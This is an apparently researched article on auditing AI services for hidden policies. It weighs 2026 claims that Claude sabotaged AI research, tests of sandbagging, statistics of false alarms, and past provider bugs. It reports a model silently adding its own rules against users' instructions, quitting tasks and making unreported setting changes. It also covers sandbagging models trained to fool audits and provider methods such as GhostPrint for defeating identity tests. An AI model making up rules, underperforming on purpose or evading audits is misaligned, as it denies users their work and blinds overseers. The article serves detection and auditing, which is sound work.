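The game also had only two sandbaggers and one team of auditors, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. The builders had trained their models to fool an audit. A model that learns to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch, especially if it discusses doing so in its visible reasoning. It might also be harder to correct through training than a model with a password.

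### The November 2026 claims about Claude

On November 24, 2026, the AI developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage research "at every stage". The post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano also released a tool called DoNotSabotage, which sent research tasks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon instead of Claude.

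A developer who posts as Astropulse shared a side-by-side comparison of two image models. Claude built one, shown after 24,000 training steps, and Gemini Neon built the other, shown after only 4,000. Astropulse also had Gemini Neon audit other projects, and reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". Removing Claude's changes reportedly made one of the developer's tools run 1.6 times faster.

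The side-by-side comparison is weak evidence because it covers only one project per model, and runs of the same agent can differ considerably. The number of steps is also a poor measure of training, because one step can process much more data than another. If the two agents chose different designs or settings, one model could learn faster without any sabotage.

The speed-up is more useful because other people could measure it. But it shows only that the code was slower than it had to be, which is true of a lot of code. Gemini Neon's judgment about intent adds little. In the auditing game, an AI agent looking for sandbagging also mistook an honest model's mistakes for it. A fairer audit would give a reviewer code from both Claude and Gemini Neon without saying which model wrote which code.

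The most specific complaint came from Jake Kozloski, head of the dating startup Keeper. He said Claude had quietly added rules that made the company's attraction model ignore users' stated preferences about skin color, and had deliberately broken a model that estimated IQ. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, Kozloski published details from the company's Claude and Slack logs that seemed to show Claude interfering with an engineer's attempts to let users match by race and skin color.

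The skin-color complaint is easier to check than a claim about poor performance, since a rule that ignores a preference is visible in the code. Claude may have silently departed from its instructions, but that wouldn't show that Anthropic wanted to hinder a competitor. More likely, Claude objected to matching people by race. Keeper could test this by asking for the same feature with height in place of skin color. The claim about IQ needs more evidence, because estimating IQ is hard and an honest attempt could easily fail.

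#### Anthropic's denial

Edwin Arbus, a member of Anthropic's communications team, replied on X that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". Arbus acknowledged the two days of hidden safeguards in June but said screenshots of the outdated system card had fueled the new claims. Cornelißen (2026) goes through the reply point by point in *Claude als Saboteur?* and notes that Anthropic had not issued a formal company statement.

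Arbus attributed many of the reports to what Anthropic calls overcaution. During a long task, Claude may make up a rule for itself and then follow it too rigidly. Arbus said this wasn't specific to machine learning and also happened with Claude Opus 5.5. He suggested asking Claude to list the rules it had made during a task and deleting any that weren't needed.

Overcaution could explain the skin-color rule at Keeper fairly well. It explains a slow training run less well, unless the logs show a rule that caused the slowness. The explanation can be tested, because if Arbus is right, the same behavior should appear in long tasks unrelated to AI.

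Saying that Anthropic didn't train Claude to sabotage work doesn't rule out that Claude might do so unprompted. Arbus did say more generally that Claude's mistakes weren't sabotage, but Anthropic would need to examine the sessions in question to support that. Arbus asked users to send their session identifiers.

One of the models involved was Claude Fable 5.2. When Anthropic launched it in November, the company said it had limited how much the model improved during training at the skills that could most directly speed up AI development. In areas such as improving the design of language models, Fable 5.2 performed at about the level of Opus 5.5. Anthropic said the restriction did not affect ordinary machine-learning research or agentic coding, and that the company did not alter these abilities while serving the model.

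A poor result from Fable 5.2 in one of the restricted areas is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, notes that the model scored below GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, on benchmarks of AI development. If Fable 5.2 also did much worse than Opus 5.5, or fell behind on ordinary machine-learning work, Anthropic's account wouldn't explain the gap.

Some behavior that Anthropic has reported could also look like sabotage to a customer. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites the system card as showing that Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, quit 63% of research tests without running an experiment. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell why the model quit, even though it looks like a lack of effort.

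#### Confessions and silent changes

Some accusers treated Claude's apologies as evidence of sabotage. Breunig, who founded the software company Cmpnd, argues that a model will almost always apologize to a frustrated user, even if it made a good choice. An apology would be useful evidence only if Claude apologized more often for sabotaged work than for honest work, and nobody had shown that.

Breunig had run into a similar problem with Claude while running experiments. After an offhand remark or a note about something to try later, Claude would change several settings in the next run without saying so. Breunig then had to find the changes and repeat the work. Telling Claude to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem. GPT and GLM models caused similar trouble, as did models whose safety restrictions had been removed, so an Anthropic-specific policy is unlikely to be the cause.

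When Breunig wrote on November 27, the accusers had offered screenshots and personal accounts, but Breunig had seen no complete logs or repeatable experiments. Keeper's logs provided more evidence, but they covered only Claude, with no other models for comparison.

### An independent test of Claude Code

Xinya Du published the first controlled measurement within days. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) kept the model and tasks the same and changed only what the prompt said about the code's purpose. The plain version gave Claude Code just the task. Another version said the code would become training data for a new model, and the strongest version added that no human would review the code.

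The first release covered 295 sessions with Claude Opus 5.5. In one task, the model had to write faster versions of kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. A kernel succeeded only if it ran, gave correct results and was faster than the standard version. In the other task, the model had to find an error that Du had planted in the training code for a small language model.

The framing may have had no effect on quality in the kernel tests. In a run with eight kinds of program, the success rate fell from 92% in the plain version to 69% in the strongest, which seemed to support the accusers. But *Claude-Sabotage* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in a larger run with 36 kinds, the strongest framing reduced success by only 7%, with a confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better, a range that includes no effect. The middle version also did worse than the strongest one, which is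 odd if the framing caused the decline.

The extra effort was more consistent. In the first kernel run, 39% of sessions with the strongest framing hit the 20-minute limit, compared with 5% of plain sessions. On the bug-fixing task, the average number of turns rose from 4.8 to 5.7, although the median time barely changed. The model doesn't seem to have stopped trying. It may have checked its work more carefully, but the study couldn't establish the reason for the extra effort.

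All 81 bug-fixing sessions ended with the right fix. That shows the framing had no large effect on this task, but the task may have been too easy to reveal a small one. If each version had 27 sessions, a true failure rate of up to about 10% in the strongest version would be consistent with observing no failures.

Another weakness of the first kernel run was that comments in the result-checking code described the study's purpose, and Claude may have read them. All versions contained the same comments, so the comments alone can't explain a difference, but they could have made Claude react more strongly to one framing.

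More importantly, every version of both tasks involved AI development. A policy that detected kernel work and weakened it would have affected the plain sessions too, so the study would have found no difference. The study also didn't test Fable 5.2 or any other company's model. By December 4, Du had expanded it to 855 sessions and added a version in which an engineer reviews every line, as described in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026). The new version helps separate the effect of mentioning training data from the effect of saying that nobody will check the work.

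### What a controlled test would need

A better test would give several models the same fixed tasks, half in AI research and half in matched work outside it. For example, the models could write kernels for a language model and for a fluid simulation, with similar calculations in each. The auditor would then calculate

gap = (Claude's success outside AI − Claude's success in AI) − (other models' success outside AI − other models' success in AI).

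Suppose Claude succeeds on 80% of the outside tasks and 60% of the AI tasks, while the other models succeed on 75% and 70%. The AI tasks are a little harder for everyone, which accounts for 5 points of Claude's 20-point drop and leaves a gap of 15 points.

Detecting a gap of that size takes many runs. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the number of sessions needed in each of the four groups is approximately

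*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / gap²,

where the sum runs over the four success rates. With these figures, *n* is about 278, so the test needs more than 1,100 sessions. It may need more still if the auditor repeats a small set of tasks, because repeated attempts at one task tend to have similar results.

Every session should start fresh, with the same tools, hardware and time limit. The auditor should record effort separately from results. Otherwise, as Cornelißen warns, a session that runs out of time can look like bad work. File names and comments shouldn't reveal the purpose of the test.

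Automatic tests should grade the code wherever possible, as they did in Du's study. If people or other models have to judge it, the auditor should hide which model wrote it and which version of the task it came from. The auditor should also publish the complete logs, including those of successful sessions, so that others can check whether the suspicious choices appear only in the failures.

Testing Fable 5.2 alongside Opus 5.5 would help distinguish the limit Anthropic announced from any unannounced ones. The auditor should analyze the restricted areas separately from ordinary machine learning, where Anthropic says the training changes had no effect. A gap that appeared only in ordinary machine learning would contradict that statement but wouldn't show whether Anthropic had caused it deliberately.

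## How often are these inferences wrong?

If a hidden policy is rare, even an accurate test for it will raise mostly false alarms. Anthropic estimated that Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Suppose an auditor had a test that flagged 98% of affected requests and only 1% of the others. In a million requests, the safeguard would affect 300, and the test would flag 294 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,700, which makes 9,997 false alarms. The share of correct flags would be

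294 / (294 + 9,997) ≈ 2.9%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate and *α* the false-positive rate,

Pr(affected | flagged) = *b* × power / [*b* × power + (1 − *b*) × *α*].

A second test whose errors are independent of the first test's would flag about 288 of the 294 affected requests again, but only about 100 of the 9,997 false alarms. About 74% of the requests flagged twice (288 of 388) would actually be affected.

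When a test is repeated, its errors usually aren't independent. Suppose a prompt contains a phrase that makes any model answer briefly, and the test counts short answers as evidence of a policy. The test will wrongly flag that prompt every time. If one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause like this, about 1,090 false alarms recur on the second test, and only 21% of the double flags are correct.

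| Share of requests the policy affects | Correct after one flag | Correct after two independent flags | Correct after two flags if a tenth of false alarms always recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 2.9% | 74% | 21% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 90% |
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% | 99% |

The base rate depends on which organizations the auditor tests. Anthropic expected the Fable 5 safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to the passage thezvi quoted. If those organizations sent 1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect 3% of their requests, and a single flag on one of their requests would be correct about 75% of the time. Any flag on a request from another organization would be a false alarm.

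Base rates are much higher in some markets. Fang and colleagues surveyed eleven relay platforms and flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. If every endpoint had been honest and their test had a 7% false-positive rate, they would have expected about three flags. So most of the twelve probably reflect real differences from the official models, although the flags don't show what caused those differences.

### What a clean control group proves

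Researchers estimate a test's false-positive rate by running it on controls that have no hidden policy. Fang and colleagues' main experiment included 16 such controls and produced no false alarms. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of 16 clean results would be (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.17. So at 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 17%.

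If a test produces no false positives in a large group of controls, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of controls. An auditor needs 299 controls with no false positives to show that the rate is below 1%. With three controls, which may be all that Hackett and Garraghan had, the limit is 63%.

Small control groups also make it hard to compare methods. Fang and colleagues ran several rival tests on the same 16 models. LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers to eight fixed questions, wrongly rejected five. IRIS, which uses patterns in models' random choices, rejected four, and model equality testing rejected one. A gap as large as five against none would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so it is modest evidence that LLMmap is worse, but a gap of one against none is no evidence of a difference. Fang and colleagues also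 had to adapt some of the rival methods, whose inventors might have set them up differently for this task.

Repeated trials on one model add less information than trials on new models. In a further experiment, Fang and colleagues tried five agent setups on each of the 16 models and got two false alarms in 80 trials, or 2.5%. Both came from the five trials of GLM-4.7-Flash, which often contradicts its own answers, and the other 15 models had none in 75. An auditor who relied on the average when testing a similarly inconsistent model would greatly underestimate the risk of a false alarm.

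### Innocent causes of a positive result

An auditor who tests an unchanged service every day at the 0.05 significance threshold should expect about 18 false alarms a year by chance alone.

Computer arithmetic can make a model's responses vary even at temperature 0. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), its models compute next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16. This format cannot store 257, so (256 + 1) + 1 comes out as 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) comes out as 258. The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is handling at once. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different token scores when the server is busy, and if two tokens are almost tied, the model may choose a different one.

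The host can also affect the result. Cai and colleagues found large differences between copies of the same model even at a reputable host, and concluded that different serving software can produce false test results. Fang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five routes. Their own test accepted all five, but IRIS rejected the one through Amazon Bedrock, with a p-value of about 0.001. A strict threshold doesn't prevent this mistake, because the difference between the hosts may be real.

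More sensitive tests detect more of these differences. Fang and colleagues' usual test accepted all nine quantized services they tried. When they compared the answers question by question with McNemar's test, four of the nine differed significantly from the reference. The added sensitivity would help someone looking for compressed models but would mislead anyone who took every difference as evidence of a substitute.

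Updates can also make an honest service fail. In the nine weeks after Fang and colleagues recorded their reference answers, Qwen3.5-397B's rate of disagreement with those answers rose from 1.7% to 7.8%. They found the same shift on the official API, so the relay wasn't responsible. If a provider releases an update gradually, two customers can get different results on the same day, and each may think the other is getting special treatment.

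A harmless instruction can also make a test wrongly reject a model. When Fang and colleagues told Kimi K2 to give approximate answers, 20% of its answers no longer matched the stored ones, and the test rejected it. A host could add such an instruction to every request without targeting any particular subject.

### The 2025 bugs that looked like throttling

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status* that the company directly addressed accusations about its motives. It denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed three overlapping bugs.

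| Bug | Dates | What went wrong | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 to September 4, with the last fixes by September 18 | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% at the peak |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no percentage given |
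| Compiler bug | From late August to September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests; no percentage given |

The routing error became much worse after Anthropic made a routine change on August 29 to how it spread requests among its servers. The 16% figure is for the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. A low error rate per request can affect many people, because someone who sends 45 messages at a 0.8% error rate has about a 30% chance of at least one error.

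Anthropic first wrote on September 9, in its incident report *Model output quality* (2025), that the bug affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem with the 16% and 30% figures came eight days later.

An outsider would have had trouble finding the routing error in early August. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong server, an auditor would have needed about 370 requests for a 95% chance of including one of them. At the peak, 18 requests would have been enough. But the routing was "sticky", meaning later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. A hundred messages in one conversation could therefore be little more informative than one message, so the auditor would have had to start many separate conversations.

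The bugs could also have misled an auditor who compared hosts. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs didn't affect those platforms. An auditor would have found that Claude worked better there than on Anthropic's own service, which is what one would expect if Anthropic were deliberately weakening it. Comparing matched topics would have been a better safeguard, because if the bugs affected all subjects equally, the gap between suspect and control questions would have stayed about the same.

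The compiler bug was especially confusing because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the behavior changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed that workaround in late August. From outside, the failures would have looked much like a policy of weakening a random share of answers.

Anthropic's denial of intent still rests on its own word, but outsiders could check some of its account. Anthropic published a test for the compiler bug, though Mike Hearn, a commenter whom InfoQ quoted, described the test as more like a way to reproduce the bug. Deliberate throttling would also be a strange explanation for Thai characters in English answers.

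### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Six months later, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. In its April 2026 update, Anthropic traced the complaints to the three changes described earlier. The lower default reasoning effort lasted from March 4 to April 7, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning from March 26 to April 10, and the limit on wordiness from April 16 to 20. All three affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the last also affected Opus 4.7. Anthropic didn't say what share of traffic each one affected.

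The changes affected different users at different times, so people reported "wildly different symptoms", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it had trouble distinguishing the early reports from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests initially didn't reproduce the problems. An outsider's failure to reproduce a complaint is therefore weak evidence against it.

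The bug shows how a software fault can look like a targeted policy. It began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. From then on, Claude Code deleted the model's older reasoning on every turn, so Claude no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices. A developer who left a session open while training a model could easily have triggered the bug, but one who fixed web pages without a break would not have. If the two had compared their experiences, they might have concluded that Claude was sabotaging AI research. An auditor could have avoided this mistake by comparing sessions with similar pauses as well as similar tasks.

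The underlying API was unaffected, so tests through it would not have detected the bug. The bug also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Someone who suspected Anthropic of quietly cutting costs might have taken this as confirmation, even though the bug made requests use more computation.

Users were right that Claude Code had become worse. When their reports were doubted, some canceled their subscriptions, and others said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, according to Fortune (2026). The mistake was to infer from the drop in quality that Anthropic intended to weaken the model. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the reasoning effort, but said it did so to reduce long waits.

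A provider's denial can also become outdated. Anthropic wrote in the April update, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than two months later, it released Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to degrade the model for some requests.

### Errors the auditor makes

An auditor who tests many topics and reports only the most suspicious one will often find something. With 20 independent topics, no hidden policies and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is

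1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 20 tests at or below 5%. In the earlier dam example, 7 refusals against 1 gave a p-value of 0.022. That would be significant if the dam collapse were the only topic tested, but not if it were the strongest result among 20 topics. With one refusal among the controls, the auditor would need at least 10 refusals on the suspected topic to meet the corrected threshold.

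The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th one with 0.05 × *k* / 20. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and reports that topic and every topic above it. Suppose these are the four smallest p-values:

| Topic | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
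|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.003 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| C | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| D | 0.022 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |

If the remaining 16 are all above their limits, the auditor reports only A under Bonferroni, and A, B and C under Benjamini–Hochberg. Both methods require the auditor to count every topic tested, including the ones that looked normal. Retesting the most suspicious topic with new questions is also a good check.

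These corrections for multiple testing reduce only the false alarms that arise by chance. Arbabi and Kerschbaum ran 24 distance tests (eight services on three subjects), for which the Bonferroni limit is about 0.002. Their two false alarms on US politics had p-values of about 0.00000004 and 0.0002, so both would still count as findings. The tests had detected real differences in the models' styles, and an auditor can't identify style as the cause by changing the threshold.

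Choosing prompts after seeing the replies can create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose a service refuses 10% of questions on every topic. An auditor asks 100 questions about a suspected topic, gets 10 refusals, and keeps the 20 "most revealing" questions, including all 10 that were refused. The service also refuses 2 of 20 randomly chosen control questions. The refusal rates now appear to be 50% and 10%, with a p-value of about 0.007. Auditors may use early replies to find promising prompts, but they have to collect new replies for the test itself, as Fang and colleagues did.

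AI judges make a similar problem worse, because auditors can run them cheaply on thousands of replies without knowing their error rates. If an auditor does know the rates, a simple formula corrects the total:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (power − false-positive rate).

Hackett and Garraghan's AI judge detected guardrails 86% of the time when they were present and reported them 33% of the time when they were absent. If it reported guardrails in 40% of the services in a survey, the share corrected for these errors would be (0.40 − 0.33) / (0.86 − 0.33), or about 13%. The correction doesn't identify which services have guardrails, and it works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new services.

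Judge models are more reliable for comparing services than for rating individual replies. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's two judges often disagreed about individual replies, with a weighted kappa as low as 0.37 on one scale, but identified the same outliers. Arbabi and Kerschbaum also excluded the judge models from the comparison group because a judge may favor its own answers.

An auditor who collects only complaints can't calculate how often a service fails. Suppose a million people use a service each day and 1% get a bad answer by chance. If 1% of those who get a bad answer post about it, there are 100 complaints. If a rumor of sabotage raises that share to 5%, there are 500, though the service hasn't changed. The timing of complaints can still be informative. Negative reports about Claude spiked on August 29, 2025, the day of the change that made the routing error worse, but Anthropic didn't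 immediately connect the two. Users who log every session, including the good ones, can check whether quality fell.

### Reported error rates compared

The table below ranks the signals by their reported false-alarm rates when researchers kept other settings the same. The comparison is rough because the studies looked for different things and some had very few controls. The false-alarm count for the distance between models' answers assumes that only DeepSeek's service on China and Meta AI Chat on Meta had real policies, which leaves 22 of the 24 tests as controls.

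| Signal | False alarms | Misses | What researchers tested | How far the figures carry over to live services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, to detect stored prompts | 1 in 100 million by design | 7 of 9 confirmed cases | Live APIs, in *CacheProbe* | The false-alarm rate should carry over, but only for caching |
| Recall of obscure facts | 0 of 44 | 0 of 155 substitutions | Live models, by Fang and colleagues | Well for full substitution if the stored answers are recent; poorly for narrow policies |
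| Status codes, wording and timing together | 0, possibly from only three controls | 0 of 162 | Guardrails that Hackett and Garraghan set up | Uncertain, especially for filters that block few prompts |
| Wording compared with a reference batch | 1 of 16, but 29 of 30 after changes in settings | 0 of 60 substitutions, but most 8-bit copies | Live models, by Fang and colleagues; altered models, by Gao and colleagues | Poorly, unless the auditor knows the service's settings |
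| Frequencies of one-word answers | 7.3% | 7.3% | 165 models, by Bruckner | Well enough to choose services for closer study |
| Distance from other models' answers | 2 of 22, or 0 of 22 if AI judges must agree | Unknown | Eight services, by Arbabi and Kerschbaum | Depends on the subject and the choice of peers |
| An AI judge reading refusals | 33% | 14% | The same guardrails as in the third row | Poorly, without controls from the same service |
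| Reply length alone | Not measured | Not measured | Website and API replies, by Lipphardt and colleagues | No error rate to carry over; a change is only a reason to investigate |

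## How could a provider hide a policy, and what could still confirm it?

Most of these error rates come from services that were not designed to fool the test. A provider that expects an audit can weaken each signal, though this usually means spending more money, slowing the service or limiting features that honest customers use.

### Disguising a reply

A provider can delay a reply but can't send it before the system has produced it, so timing is easy to fake when a policy makes replies faster. To hide that a prompt was blocked, the provider only needs to add a delay. In the controlled test by Zhang and colleagues, an added delay made lowered reasoning effort look almost normal. None of the services that added one passed their audit, because the audit compares answers, not timing.

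A delay must be designed carefully to be convincing. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes one meant to stop customers from using response times to learn what other people have sent to a shared cache. When the system suspects probing, it runs the model at full speed but holds back the output. It picks a waiting time from the range that uncached requests currently take, then delays every piece of the reply by the same amount. A fixed waiting time would look wrong whenever the server got busier, and delaying only the first piece would release the pieces behind it in a burst. A provider could hide a quick block in the same way. To hide a switch to a smaller model, it would also have to slow the later tokens.

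Policies that slow a reply are harder to hide. If a guardrail gives prompts on one subject an extra 80-millisecond check, the provider has to delay all other prompts by 80 milliseconds to hide it. If the first token normally takes one second, every customer waits 8% longer for it. Yan and Zhang describe a similar problem with caches, where making every reply as slow as the slowest uncached ones would eliminate time savings of up to 73%.

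Providers can also send tokens in groups, which hides the gaps between them. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested this as a defense against eavesdroppers who try to identify the subject of an encrypted conversation from the size and timing of its data packets. With groups of five tokens, the attack's score on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, where 100% means perfect detection. An auditor should also lose little information, because they can still divide the writing time by the number of tokens to get the average pace.

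A provider could defeat tests that look for stock phrases, like the one by Hackett and Garraghan, by having a model write each refusal afresh. If nine blocked prompts bring nine different apologies, no single sentence stands out. This hides which component refused, but an auditor can still count the refusals. The provider also has to pay for a model to write each apology, whereas a preset sentence costs almost nothing. The provider could avoid visible refusals altogether by giving vague answers of normal length, which cost about as much to generate as good ones.

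Withholding log-probabilities is simpler, and some providers already do it. An auditor then has to estimate probabilities by counting answers, and needs about 9,600 replies to measure a probability near 50% to within one percentage point. Honest developers also lose a convenient way to check how sure a model is about a classification.

A provider can also apply a policy to only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that random substitution greatly weakens tests that compare batches of replies, but it also reduces the provider's savings. If the substitute costs 90% less to run, rerouting 4% of requests saves only 3.6%. Cheating by a smaller amount on each request is likewise harder to detect but saves less. In audits of reasoning effort, Zhang and colleagues calculate that halving the paid answer's advantage roughly quadruples the number of request pairs needed.

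### Passing an identity test

An audit that uses the same questions every time is easy to recognize. Fang and colleagues warn that a relay can forward only those questions to the real model. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, tested this with small open models. They trained a simple classifier on most of LLMmap's questions and sent anything it flagged to a stronger model. The weak models' pass rates rose from 4–12% to 35–70%. Rerouting didn't help at all against a different classifier, which identifies models from their replies to ordinary chat prompts, because nothing marked those prompts as an audit.

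The paper's main attack, GhostPrint, trains the weak model to pass the audit. The provider collects the strong model's answers to audit-style questions and fine-tunes the weak model to imitate them. It also has the weak model write several answers to each question, picks the one that does best on the provider's own copy of the test, and trains the model on those picks. The table shows how often the weak models passed before and after this training.

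| Weak model and its target | LLMmap | Classifier of chat replies | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B posing as Gemma 7B | 12.0% → 95.0% | 7.2% → 58.5% | 6.7% → 23.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B posing as Qwen2 7B | 4.0% → 76.0% | 7.4% → 71.3% | 33.3% → 40.0% |
| Phi-3 3.8B posing as Phi-3 14B | 6.0% → 80.0% | 28.8% → 64.0% | 43.3% → 60.0% |

GhostPrint was much better at fooling LLMmap, which sends prompts such as "Which model is this?", than at fooling model equality testing. The percentages in the last column are consistent with 30 trials each. For Gemma, that would mean 2 passes before training and 7 after. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

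Running several tests together makes spoofing harder. Zhang, Li and Wang trained each weak model to fool all three tests. If the tests' errors are independent, the pass rates suggest that these models would pass all three only 8% to 21% of the time. But the real models would pass all three only 68% to 91% of the time, so an auditor who required three passes would wrongly reject many honest services.

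Zhang, Li and Wang explain why imitation can work with a simplified analysis of one layer of a model. Let *R* be the difference between the strong model's weight matrix and the weak model's. Cheap fine-tuning can add a correction of rank *r*, which means it can adjust the layer's output in at most *r* independent directions. If the auditor's classifier views the output through a matrix *C*, the smallest worst-case difference the provider can achieve is

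error = *σ*ᵣ₊₁(*C*ᵀ*R*),

the (*r* + 1)th largest singular value of *C*ᵀ*R*. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. If the classifier looks at no more than *r* directions, the error is zero and the fake passes. If it looks at more directions than the provider can correct, some error can remain. In this analysis, a small correction can't make a weak layer match a much stronger one on every possible input.

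GhostPrint also didn't make the weak models more capable. After training, the smaller Gemma model solved 8.7% of the grade-school math problems in a standard test, compared with 49.6% for the model it imitated. With about 16 such problems per model, an auditor would detect that gap 80% of the time. For Phi-3, where the corresponding scores were 78.0% and 85.5%, the auditor would need about 410 problems per model. The provider could forward math problems to the real model, but each such exception reduces its savings. Zhang, Li and Wang didn't test any of the largest models, so we can't tell from their work how well GhostPrint would disguise a substitute for Claude or GPT-6.

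### When the same model keeps answering

Identity tests look for a second model, but steering and fine-tuning don't need one. Steering changes the activations *h* at some layer to

*h*′ = *h* + *cv*,

where *v* is a fixed vector and *c* sets the strength of the push. The extra work is a few thousand additions, while a large model does billions of operations for each token, so the delay is far too small to measure over a network. Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights needs little more.

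The advertised model still writes the answer, so it recalls the same obscure facts, and the response gives the correct model name. An auditor looking for a fallback behind Fable 5's hidden safeguard would not have found one, however good the test.

If the classifier that selects requests checks every request, its delay doesn't reveal the policy either. The weaker answers are then the only evidence left.

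### The limit on every black-box test

Let *P* be the probability distribution of everything an auditor could record from an honest service, including the text, timing and status codes. Let *Q* be the same distribution for a service with a hidden policy. The total variation distance measures how different they are:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible records *y*. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. If the honest service answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, and the policy lowers the share of "yes" answers to 60%, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

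A test amounts to choosing which records to flag. No set of records can differ in probability between the two services by more than the total variation distance, so for every test,

power − false-positive rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

An auditor who asks the yes-or-no question once and accepts a 5% false-positive rate can therefore detect the policy at most 15% of the time. Asking more questions can increase the distance. But if the replies to all the auditor's questions have the same distribution as an honest service's, the distance stays at zero no matter how many questions there are. The auditor then flags a service with the policy exactly as often as an honest one.

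A policy must change some users' replies to have any effect, so a provider can't hide it from everyone. But to fool auditors, the provider only has to imitate an honest service on the prompts they send. An auditor's best chance of detecting the policy is therefore to send the same kinds of prompts as the affected users.

The inequality also assumes that the auditor knows *P*. Outsiders usually don't know *P* for a closed model, so a real audit can fail even when the distance is large.

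### Finding a narrow trigger

If a policy affects a share *b* of requests, the chance that *n* random requests include at least one affected request is

1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ.

With *b* = 0.03%, this gives the earlier figure of about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of encountering Fable 5's hidden safeguard. If the auditor guesses the right subject and the policy affects one in ten requests about it, 29 requests about that subject give the same chance.

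One bad answer rarely proves that a hidden policy exists, because ordinary answers can be bad too. The auditor has to detect an increase in the share of bad answers. The table gives the approximate number of requests needed in each of two groups, suspect and control, to detect that increase with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The calculations use the rates from the earlier example, in which 5% of ordinary answers and all answers affected by the policy are bad.

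| Requests the auditor sends | Share affected | Bad answers under the policy | Requests for a 95% chance of one affected answer | Requests per group to detect the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all traffic | 0.03% | 5.03% | 10,000 | 9.2 million |
| Right subject, policy acts occasionally | 10% | 14.5% | 29 | 149 |
| Right subject, policy acts often | 50% | 52.5% | 5 | 11 |

An auditor who isn't sure which subject the policy covers can test several. With 60 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the test in the middle row would take about 330 suspect requests per subject, or about 20,000 in all, plus as many controls. That is still a tiny fraction of 9.2 million, but the tests will miss the policy if its subject isn't among the candidates.

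### How auditors can avoid special treatment

Auditors can make their queries look like normal use. Zhu and colleagues send each ordinary user prompt only once, because a cheating provider may choose the model based on the prompt or the customer's earlier requests. But this rules out repeating a prompt to tell an input filter from an output filter.

Puzzle-based audits are easier to recognize. Zhang and colleagues keep changing the numbers, but a relay that learned to recognize Nim could still pass the audit by giving Nim prompts the reasoning effort customers paid for and giving all other prompts less.

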